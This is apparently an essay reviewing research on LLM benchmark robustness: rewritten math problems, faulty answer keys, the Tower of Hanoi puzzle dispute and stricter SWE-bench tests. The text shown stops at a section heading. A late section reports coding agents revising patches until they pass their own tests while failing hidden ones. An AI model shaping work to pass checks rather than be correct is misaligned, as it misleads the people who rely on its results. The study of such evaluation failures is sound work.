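Another original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and asks only for the smallest such integer, which is 10. o1-mini correctly found the solutions 10 and 13 but gave both, as the original question would have required. It was right in 15 of 20 further attempts and made the same mistake in the other five.

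A model that had never seen the originals might also overlook an unusual condition. Researchers could measure how often that happens by putting the same conditions into newly written problems. A simpler check is to count how often a wrong answer matches the original problem's answer. The two matched in 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard versions and in less than 10% of errors for most models. Models do sometimes fail by giving the original answer, but this accounts for a small part of the drop.

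Huang and colleagues also showed each model the original problem and its solution before asking the new one. This helped most models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. They attribute the new failures to the example misleading the model, but o1-mini's answers vary between runs, which could produce the same pattern. The original problem was also a more useful example than a random problem on the same subject. o1-mini scored 78.5% with the original and 76.0% with the random one.

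### How PutnamGAP changes a problem

The PutnamGAP benchmark separates changes of notation from changes to the mathematics. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, collected all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. They made five variants of each problem, for a total of 5,255. Most of the original problems ask for a proof.

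Four of the versions rename the symbols without changing the mathematics, so the correct answer stays the same. A radius called r becomes "radius", an unrelated word such as "monument", a misleading term such as "perimeterlength", or a random string such as "qzxwvtnp".

The fifth version changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. For example, one original problem has a buoy made of a cylinder and two cones, all of the same height, and asks which shape holds the most for a given surface area. The changed version has one cone of half the height, and the flat bottom of the cylinder counts towards the area. Both solutions express the area and volume in terms of height and radius, eliminate one variable, differentiate, check the endpoints and work out the best ratio. The algebra can still get harder, as it does here, where the best ratio changes from 2√5/5 to the root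 of a cubic equation, about 1.55.

OpenAI's o3 produces the changed-setting versions in five steps:

1. Break the official solution into claims and record which claims depend on which.
2. Replace each claim with a short description of the method, such as "move terms".
3. Change one of the objects the proof starts from. For example, a + b ≥ 2√(ab) can become a + b + c ≥ 2√(ab + ac), which is the same inequality with b + c in place of b.
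4. Carry the change through the rest of the proof.
5. Write a question that the new proof answers.

Five separate runs of o3, each given the original problem and both solutions, then judge the result. All five must accept it in two consecutive rounds. If any run rejects it, o3 repairs the problem and the process continues for up to 15 rounds. All 1,051 candidates passed, 987 of them without repair. Hao and colleagues checked 10% of the accepted versions by hand and found no substantive errors.

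The reported chance of a flawed problem passing is less than one in ten billion. This figure assumes that the five judges make mistakes independently, but they are all the same model and probably share blind spots. It also assumes a 4% error rate for each judge, based on one wrong decision in a sample of 25 rejected problems. That sample shows how often judges reject a good problem, but the calculation should use how often they accept a flawed one.

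At least one flawed problem did pass, and it is among the four examples that the paper discusses in detail. The original problem defines three series,

$$u = 1 + \frac{x^3}{3!} + \dots, \quad v = x + \frac{x^4}{4!} + \dots, \quad w = \frac{x^2}{2!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} + \dots,$$

and asks for a proof that $u^3+v^3+w^3-3uvw = 1$. The new version adds 1 to $u$ and asks for a proof that the expression always equals 8. This is false. The expression equals 8 at $x = 0$ but about 8.008 at $x = 1$. Hao and colleagues present o3's failure on this problem as an example of a model abandoning a plan that works, but no valid proof exists.

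Another of the four examples asks for the length of "the segment whose end-points are" two points on a curve. o3 reasonably gave the straight-line distance, but the expected answer is the length along the curve. Faulty problems are more likely to appear among a model's failures, so finding two among these four is weak evidence of the error rate in the whole set. But they do account for some of the measured drop.

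### What the PutnamGAP losses mean

Hao and colleagues tested 18 models, asking each question once. A language model graded the answers, with especially strict instructions for proofs.

| Model | Original | Renamed, average of four versions | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 73.8% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 56.7% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 49.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
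| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 5.3% | 3.0% |

In the published scores for each model, the median drop was about 12 points for the changed setting and between 1 and 3 points for the four kinds of renaming, but the paper's text reports medians of 10.3 points for the changed setting and 2.1 for the most damaging renaming.

The loss rates look far worse. The median model lost 40% of its correct answers when the symbols changed and 70% when the setting changed. A 40% loss seems hard to reconcile with a drop of 1 to 3 points, but the models also solved many renamed problems whose originals they had failed. Combining the average scores with the loss rates for all models together (33.8% and 57.3%) gives these approximate figures:

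| Per 1,000 questions | Renamed | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 283 | 283 |
| Right answers lost | 96 | 162 |
| Right answers gained | 72 | 62 |
| Net loss | 24 | 100 |

When the symbols were renamed, the models gained about three correct answers for every four they lost, so much of the 40% may be ordinary variation between runs rather than an effect of the names. When the setting was changed, losses far outnumbered gains, so chance can't explain most of the difference.

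Hao and colleagues don't report a re-run baseline, but they ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on a sample of 87 problems. It solved 43.7%, 43.7% and 40.2% of the originals, and between 17% and 22% of the changed-setting versions. The drop was consistent across runs, but these totals don't show whether the model solved the same problems each time.

Other results suggest that it often didn't. When four of the models retried renamed problems they had failed, they solved 24% of them. Strict grading probably adds to the variation, because small gaps can decide whether an answer passes. On renamed problems, the loss rate was 40% for proofs and 24% for calculations.

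PutnamGAP also contains some re-runs by accident. The buoy problem has no symbols to rename, so its four renamed versions are identical to the original question. Only the reference solution given to the grader changes. If a model solves the original but fails one of these versions, the cause must be variation between runs or the grading. Collecting all such problems would give a partial baseline without new testing.

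### How much of the drop is difficulty

To check whether the changed settings made problems harder, Hao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare each original with its new version. They gave it both problems and both solutions, but didn't tell it which was the original or how any model had performed on either. It judged 487 of the new versions harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same.

On the 537 pairs judged equally difficult, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%. On the remaining pairs, the drop works out to about 17 points. The equally difficult pairs make up half the test but account for less than a fifth of the total drop, which suggests that most of the drop comes from the variants being harder.

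Renaming the symbols in the same 537 problems lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Changing the setting therefore lowered accuracy by one to three points more than renaming did, if the model judged difficulty correctly. Hao and colleagues also looked at 333 pairs with problems and solutions of similar length. On those pairs, changing the setting lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and the worst renaming lowered it by 3.1. They acknowledge that neither check fully controls for difficulty, and claim only that the drop isn't confined to the pairs judged harder.

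They conclude more broadly that the strongest models' main weakness is carrying a proof plan into a new setting, citing the gap between renamed and changed-setting problems, which does not close as models get stronger. But if the changed setting simply made problems harder by the same amount for every model, the effect would be much the same. If it lowers every model's log-odds of a correct answer by 0.65, the Rasch model predicts drops of 13 to 16 points for the five strongest models, and the actual drops were 12 to 15.

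A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also did much worse on the changed-setting versions. Of 76 problems it answered in both forms, it got 24 right only in the original form and 6 right only in the changed-setting form. This shows that the versions remain harder for newer models, but it doesn't show why.

The results show a possible sign of memorisation. About half the problems were already in Putnam-AXIOM, an earlier public benchmark. Changing the setting lowered scores by 12.1 points on those problems and 7.7 on the rest, while renaming lowered them by 2.7 and 1.8. The public problems may have appeared more often in the models' training data. But they may also be easier, in which case the models had more correct answers to lose.

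### Giving the model the start of a solution

A model that solves an original problem but fails the new version may be missing the right idea or may have made a mistake along the way. Hao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving four models the beginning of a solution to problems they had failed. Some attempts began with the expert solution, cut off at its first equation, and others with the model's own successful solution to the original, with the new names filled in.

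| Help given | Renamed problems then solved | Changed-setting problems then solved |
|---|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt | 23–27% | 16% |
| Start of the expert solution | 35–44% | 23% |
| Start of the model's own solution | 23–31% | Not applicable |

For renamed problems, the expert opening helped significantly more than a second attempt alone, but the model's own opening did not. The expert opening led to success where a second attempt at the same problem failed in 90 cases, and the reverse happened in 28.

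For changed settings, the same counts were 15 and 6, a difference that is not statistically significant. Hao and colleagues conclude that an expert opening helps models recover from failures caused by renaming but not from those caused by a new setting. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the ratios of 90 to 28 and 15 to 6 are fairly similar and the second comparison has only about a quarter as many cases. The result for changed settings is compatible with no benefit, but also with one about as large as for renamed problems.

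The start of an expert solution also makes a problem easier, whatever caused the earlier failure. A useful control would give the same help on original problems that the models had failed. If it helped just as much there, we would learn little from the experiment about the effect of renaming.

Some failures weren't mathematical mistakes. When the names were misleading, 63% of Claude Opus 4's losses came from very short responses, which Hao and colleagues interpret as the model giving up. Such responses were rare for most models, but they are another reason to count wrong answers and abandoned attempts separately.

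### Rewriting questions until models fail them

Researchers can also use models' results to decide how to make a question harder. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) first had 35 language models answer 2,000 difficult mathematics questions. They used item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model, to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

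They then trained a small network to predict which of two questions is harder. It is right for about 72% of random pairs. Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions, rewarding rewrites that the network rated harder than the original and GPT-5-mini judged correct. The rewrites add steps, tighten conditions, change numbers or include distracting information, and most do several of these.

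Li and colleagues applied this to 30 AIME problems and 40 from the AMC, an easier competition. They report an average drop of 21.73% relative to each model's original score. For the models in their main table, the average drop is about 9 percentage points. On the AIME problems, GPT-5 went from 28 to 26 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 27, and Llama 4 Scout went from 9 to 1, a relative drop of 89%.

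They conclude from these percentages that proprietary models are generally more robust. But the proprietary models were also mostly stronger, and the Rasch table above shows that a uniform increase in difficulty lowers a weak model's score by a larger percentage. Comparing log-odds would be better, although scores on 30 or 40 problems are too imprecise for us to conclude much about a single model.

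To show that the drop isn't just due to difficulty, Li and colleagues looked at rewrites that change only the wording, the numbers or the amount of distracting information. They assume that these rewrites are no harder for people, and found that models lost significantly more correct answers than they gained. This shows that the rewrites are harder for models, but the assumption about people is untested because no people took the test. New numbers or distractions can make questions harder for people too. Li and colleagues' measure of difficulty can't be used to check the assumption, since it is based on which questions models fail.

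### Searching for the hardest numbers

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, search for the names and numbers that make a problem hardest for a particular model. They insert these into templates from three sources, including the 100 in GSM-Symbolic, so every version of a problem requires the same sequence of operations.

The search needs a score that shows when a model is getting into difficulty, even before it gives a wrong answer. Mondorf and colleagues first collect the model's correct responses to 200 versions of a template. For each response, they average the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it writes. They then measure how unusual a new response is:

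$$(H-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(H-\mu).$$

Here $H$ is the average activation for the new response, $\mu$ is the mean for the correct responses, and $\Sigma$ describes how the correct responses vary. A large value means the response differs from the correct ones in ways they rarely differ from each other. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong answer had a higher value than a right one 80% of the time.

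The search changes one name or number at a time and keeps the 16 versions with the highest values. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B typically got none of the remaining versions right. The next table compares all the versions the search examined in 15 rounds with the same number of random versions.

| Model | Drop from GSM8K, random versions | Drop from GSM8K, searched versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7% | 17.6% |
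| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 9.0% |

Mondorf and colleagues argue that random sampling overstates robustness because it misses the versions most likely to cause failure. That is true if we want to know how badly a model can fail, but random versions are still the right choice for estimating how often it will fail on ordinary problems. Their search examines up to 3,840 versions of each template and is designed to move towards failures, so even a fairly reliable model should do worse on the versions the search finds.

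The steps stay the same, but the difficulty changes because a search over numbers tends to find awkward arithmetic, which is also harder for people. Each model also gets its own set of versions, so the two drops in the right-hand column come from different tests. Researchers could learn more by giving the versions found for one model to other models and to people. If everyone struggles, the search has mostly found hard arithmetic, but if only the first model struggles, it has found a weakness of that model.

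The difficult versions are useful for training. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest third of the versions it had failed raised its accuracy on templates it hadn't trained on from 69% to 83%, compared with 73% after training on the easiest third. The weaknesses the search finds are therefore at least partly shared between problems.

### Correcting a harder test for its difficulty

Sometimes researchers have a model's score on a harder test and want to know how it would do on the original one. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, do this by measuring accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. The estimated score on the original test is

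$$\sum_h p(h)\,A(h),$$

where $A(h)$ is the model's accuracy on items of difficulty $h$, and $p(h)$ is the share of the original test with that difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. It scores 75% on a test with equal numbers of each. If 80% of the original items are easy, its estimated score there is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%.

The method was tested on three sets of images, each sorted into five levels of difficulty by the average error of other classifiers. For CIFAR-10, the harder set was half ordinary images and half images chosen from the most difficult ones. A classifier trained on images of this kind scored 69.0% on the harder set. The method predicted that it would score 76.4% on the original images, and it scored 76.7%.

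The correction works only if the hard items in the new test are typical of the original test's hard items. When Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also changed the mix of categories among the hard images, one prediction was 78.8%, but the measured score was 75.0%.

This is a serious limitation for rewritten mathematics problems. The hard versions in MATH-Perturb are designed to make a familiar method fail, unlike most hard problems in MATH. Reweighting the hard versions would therefore not reliably recover a model's score on the originals.

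An alternative is to measure how much harder the variant is, using solvers who can't have memorised the original, and then predict what a model should score on it. For example, students might get 70% on the original and 50% on the variant, a fall of 0.85 in log-odds. With the same fall, a model that scores 88% on the original should score about 76% on the variant. If it scores 65%, the added difficulty leaves 11 points unexplained.

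The prediction is only as precise as the estimated shift. If the students' results are compatible with any shift from 0.6 to 1.1, the model's expected score is anywhere from 80% to 71%. A score of 65% would be lower than expected from difficulty alone, but 72% would be within the expected range.

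## Checking that a variant's questions and answer key are sound

Some variants contain questions that a correct answer can't pass. The answer key may be wrong, the question may have no solution, or the grader may reject a right answer because of its format. In programming benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, faulty tests can reject working code. In a table of scores, these defects look the same as fragile reasoning. If 30% of a variant's questions are impossible to pass and a model solves 90% of the rest, it scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. If it scored 90% on the original test, its score is 27 points lower on the variant, although its ability hasn't changed.

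| Accuracy on sound items | Score when 30% of items are impossible | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 68.6% | 29.4 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 63.0% | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 35.0% | 15.0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 14.0% | 6.0 | 0.4 |

Log-odds are a good way to compare drops in score when a variant is harder for every model, but they mislead when its questions or answer key are faulty. The strongest models then show the largest drops, which readers could easily mistake for memorisation. A better sign of faults is that no model scores above a shared ceiling, in this case 70%.

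A faulty key can also reward the wrong models. If the key for the hair-mask problem is still 18, a model that recites the memorised answer passes and one that solves the problem fails. In general, if a share $d$ of the items is faulty, the expected score is

$$(1-d)\,a + d\,m,$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy on the sound items and $m$ is its chance of matching the key on the faulty ones. The 63% above assumes that $m$ is zero.

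### Checking the items in order

The first step is to have someone who hasn't seen the answer key solve every question, as GSM1k's makers did. This check misses an ambiguity when the solver makes the same unstated assumption as the question's writer. It can also make the variant easier, because discarding questions the solver gets wrong can remove sound but difficult ones.

A program can then recompute the answers, or search for a solution when many are valid. This works well for thousands of variants with changed numbers, but the program calculates what its author had in mind, even if the question leaves out necessary information. The formula for the GSM-Symbolic question about the cod was probably correct despite the missing weights. Programs usually can't check a proof written in ordinary language, but they can test the claim at a few values. Substituting $x = 1$ would have exposed the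 false identity in PutnamGAP.

Next, reviewers should read each rewrite beside its original and check that the meaning is the same. They will notice a missing condition more easily than an error that emerges only halfway through the solution. Reviewers who have read the original may also miss a gap because they fill in the missing fact from memory, so it would help if some reviewers saw only the rewrite.

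After the models take the test, researchers should inspect every item that all the strong models failed, especially if the models gave the same "wrong" answer. This check misses faulty items that some of the models passed. It also favors the models, because reviewers who read only the failures will find errors that lowered the models' scores but overlook errors that gave them undeserved points. Reading a random sample of the passed items as well would reduce this bias.

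The last step is to remove the faulty items and their originals, then rescore every model on the rest. In the example above, the score rises from 63% back to 90%. But complicated questions are more likely to contain mistakes, so the cleaned subset may be easier than a fully corrected variant. Researchers should publish both scores and the number of items they removed.

### When the same model writes and judges

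Language models can do much of this checking cheaply, but a judge from the same family as the model that wrote a question may misread it in the same way. This may have happened with the PutnamGAP variants, which o3 both wrote and approved.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which repeated the GSM-Symbolic experiments in March 2026, illustrates how much the choice of judge can matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and Opus accepted 36% while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%. GPT-5.5 may just be stricter, but Opus may also have overlooked ambiguities in its own writing.

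One rejected clause mentions that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change his total. An accepted clause describes a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, but the customer is buying fewer.

Before this audit, the new questions produced almost the same drop in accuracy as the original study had found. On the clauses that passed, accuracy fell by only 0 to 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of the drops was statistically significant under either judge. Progress since 2024 can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o's score fell sharply in the original study.

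This is good evidence that ambiguous wording caused much of the original drop, though the original clauses may have differed from the new ones. GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 questions, too few to rule out a drop of a few points. Its strict standard may also have removed some irrelevant but tempting clauses, which best test whether a model can ignore a distraction.

### Flagging questions from the pattern of answers

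Reading thousands of questions is slow, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use models' results to decide which questions experts should read first. They start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. They show that if this average captures everything the results reveal about a model's ability, the answers must follow the Rasch model. In that model, a stronger AI model has a better chance on every question, so models that solve one question should also tend to solve the others.

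A question that weak models solve and strong models fail breaks this pattern. To find such questions, they

1. record which models answered each question correctly,
2. calculate the correlation between each pair of questions, using a measure designed for right-or-wrong data (the tetrachoric correlation),
3. average each question's correlations with all the others, and
4. send the questions with the lowest averages to an expert.

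One question asks for the total cost of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The answer is $7, but the grader rejected "$7.00", so models that used the question's own price format were marked as wrong.

Experts reviewed the 50 questions that the method ranked most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. On GSM8K, the expert found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed.

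These figures should be compared with random selection. Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the grader, so 50 questions picked at random would include about 15 invalid ones. Precision also doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method misses. On GSM8K, its detection rate fell quickly after the first flags, and each of the three statistics they tried missed some faulty questions.

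They also had OpenAI's o1 review those 100 questions, and they report that it identified the invalid ones with 98% precision. Only about 30 were invalid, so a single false alarm would lower precision to about 97%. The 98% may therefore be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly. Under either reading, o1 did well at spotting grading errors, a task that takes people a long time because they have to read the models' responses.

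The correlation method can't detect impossible questions. If every model fails a question, the scores on it don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Such questions produced the 63% score above, and researchers have to look for them separately.

A sound question can also have a low correlation. It may test a different skill from the rest of the benchmark, or strong models may fail it because they memorised the original and give the old answer. Deleting flagged questions automatically could therefore remove the best evidence of memorisation in a variant. Truong and colleagues use the flags only to guide human review.

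Another obstacle is the number of models needed. *Fantastic Bugs* recommends 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. Stanford AIMS Lab's data release for the paper covers 180 models and 21,905 questions, but new variants rarely have results from so many models. MATH-Perturb and PutnamGAP, for example, each tested 18.

### The revision of FrontierMath

Even problems written and vetted by experts can have a high error rate. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, and it released a corrected version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page gives the share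 of problems with errors as 42%.

| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |

Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. In its earlier analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed that 10% had errors, to be cautious. Models had solved 57% of the problems by then, and Epoch AI estimated that about 20% were probably out of reach. But if a third of the problems were impossible to pass, only about 10% were both sound and unsolved, so many of the problems that looked too hard for AI may have been broken.

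The errors also limited how high a model could score. If all of them caused the grader to reject right answers, a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the old version. If only the errors flagged as fatal did, it would have scored about 67%. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. Researchers can regrade old answers if only the answer key changed, but models must redo any problem whose wording changed.

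Correcting a test doesn't necessarily change the ranking of models. If every model is marked wrong on the faulty problems, removing them raises all scores in the same proportion. Rankings change when some models match a faulty key and others don't, or when scores are so close that a few problems decide the order. On GSM8K, where the best models are only a few points apart, Truong and colleagues report that an earlier revision moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-last to second place.

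Errors in FrontierMath are harder to find because only twelve of its problems are public and most outsiders can't check the rest. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of it.

### The dispute over unsolvable puzzles

The best-known argument about faulty items concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacks of blocks.

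A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also started writing less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability and had trouble carrying out exact steps.

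Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by Claude Opus, objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The boat held three people, which allows at most five pairs to cross. Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted all attempts at these as failures. A simple program would have caught the error by searching every arrangement, since six pairs and a boat allow at most 2¹³ = 8,192.

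Lawsen's other main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long to write out. A puzzle with $n$ disks needs at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens. The last column below shows the chance of a perfect solution if a model gets each move right 99% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
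| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Under 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

A 13-disk solution can't fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens, but the models were already failing at about eight disks. Lawsen's first draft put the maximum at six or seven disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at each step of their reasoning. Readers pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. In the revised comment, Lawsen argues instead that models stop early to keep their answers short, and quotes one that said it was doing so. When asked for a program that solves 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that they could reproduce the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that they could carry it out move by move.

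In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the collapse happened well within the token limit. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. The models also mostly failed the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves. The unsolvable puzzles therefore account for only part of the reported collapse.

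In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, so not all reasoning models share the failure with three pairs. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which is easier than it sounds because two pairs can cross and one can return, repeatedly, without separating an actor from their agent. The model struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

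Researchers asked Gemini for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long outputs. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, so output limits can't fully explain its failures.

An accumulation of small errors is a more plausible explanation. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models had to give the first moves for ten disks with shuffled labels, so that they couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched a model of accumulating random errors. DeepSeek-R1's results in the original study roughly fit this pattern too. It solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. At the same accuracy per move, it should solve about 3% of the nine-disk puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues found that its performance collapsed at nine disks.

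They reject a related explanation, that random sampling causes the collapse, because DeepSeek-R1 also failed at temperature 0. But even at temperature 0, the model's most likely next move can be wrong at some point in a long solution. Accumulating errors would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help, since they already knew it and made mistakes carrying it out. Such errors limit the models on long tasks, but they give no reason to think that the models memorised their correct solutions to small puzzles.

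Newer models have shown the same pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by more capable models. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain puzzle size. They argue that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, so a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. But in the Tower of Hanoi each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a solver with constant accuracy per move would seem to collapse suddenly. They also define the collapse point as the size where accuracy falls fastest, and even a gradual decline would have such a point.

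## Retesting solutions to programming tasks

Researchers can save the code a model writes for a programming task and grade it again with stricter tests, without running the model a second time. Each test is a short program that runs the code and checks what it does. Because the code stays the same, the re-run baseline is close to 100%, and only a few unreliable tests give different results on identical code. If a solution passes the old tests but fails the new ones, either it was wrong all along or the new tests are unfair. Finding out whether the model would solve a similar task still requires a new attempt.

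### How SWE-bench grades a solution

Most of this research uses SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023 with 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task has four parts:

1. The issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature.
2. The repository, which contains the project's code as it was before the fix.
3. The gold patch, which is the change the project's developers made to resolve the issue.
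4. The hidden tests, which mostly come from the same change.

The model sees only the issue and the repository, and has to write its own patch. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, and the patch must pass every test in both. The first set contains tests that failed before the developers' fix, and the second contains regression tests, which already passed before it.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after professional developers had reviewed 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound. But the tests still came from developers checking their own fixes, not every fix someone else might write. Some tests accept wrong patches or reject correct ones.

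### Adding tests to catch wrong patches

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of a weak test. The plotting library seaborn mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to two variables, x and y. The test covers only data in which both are missing, so a patch can pass without handling cases where only one is missing.

*UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. These exposed 345 wrong patches. On SWE-bench Verified, it strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks, and the scores of the four leading systems fell by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points.

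Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found many more weak tests by deliberately looking for wrong patches that could pass. Their method has four main steps:

1. Find the lines of code connected to the gold patch, and have a language model write tests that run them.
2. Loosen any new test that accepts only the gold patch's way of solving the problem.
3. Have a language model write subtly wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each one is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch.
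4. Add tests that catch the wrong patches, and loosen any that reject patches equivalent to the gold one.

This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in Verified. Yu and colleagues then regraded 11,041 patches from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, so 80.2% still passed.

| System | Original score | Score with stricter tests | Loss rate | Change in rank |
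|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 21% | 1st to 5th |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 16% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 20% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 17% | 4th to 3rd |

All 30 systems changed rank, but these four started within ten tasks of each other, so small differences in their losses could reorder them. The average score fell by 14.6 points. Unlike most of the drops in earlier sections, this one includes no offsetting gains, because adding tests can turn a pass into a failure but not the reverse.

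Yu and colleagues describe all the rejected patches as incorrect, but some cases are debatable. In one task, the web framework Django must pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed it. They failed a new test that used other kinds of password. If Django allows a password to be stored as a number, these patches have a bug. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, requires only the new way of passing the password. Their voting step checks whether a behaviour is relevant to the issue, which is a looser standard than whether the issue requires it.

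### When a model tests its own patch

Some coding agents write a test based on the issue and revise their patch until it passes. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) checked how often such patches also pass the hidden tests, using two older models and 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They use "test overfitting" to mean that a patch works only for the tests the agent could see, not that a model's benchmark score is too high.

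| Model | Patch | Passed the model's own test | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First version | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Revised after failing | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| GPT-4o | First version | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | Revised after failing | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |

Revision improved results on the models' own tests more than on the hidden tests. After revision, 22 more of Claude's patches passed Claude's own tests, but only 8 of these passed the hidden tests. One of the 8 had already passed them before the revision, and two other tasks went from solved to unsolved, so the net gain was five solved tasks. The revised patches may also have failed more often because they came from harder tasks, where the first attempt had not worked.

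Even when Claude couldn't see the test and learned only whether its patch had passed, 13 of the 18 revisions that passed that test failed the hidden tests. Showing Claude the hidden tests worked much better, but 13 of the 223 patches that passed them broke something else in the project.

The hidden tests may cause some of these failures. In one task, the issue is that Django displays stored data as {'foo': 'bar'} instead of {"foo": "bar"}, the standard JSON format. A revised patch corrects this, but leaves a placeholder where the data can't be written as JSON. The hidden tests require the original Python text in that case, which the issue doesn't mention. Ahmed and colleagues don't separate failures caused by bad patches from those caused by bad tests, so their percentages don't measure only wrong code.

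### Wrong patches and added requirements

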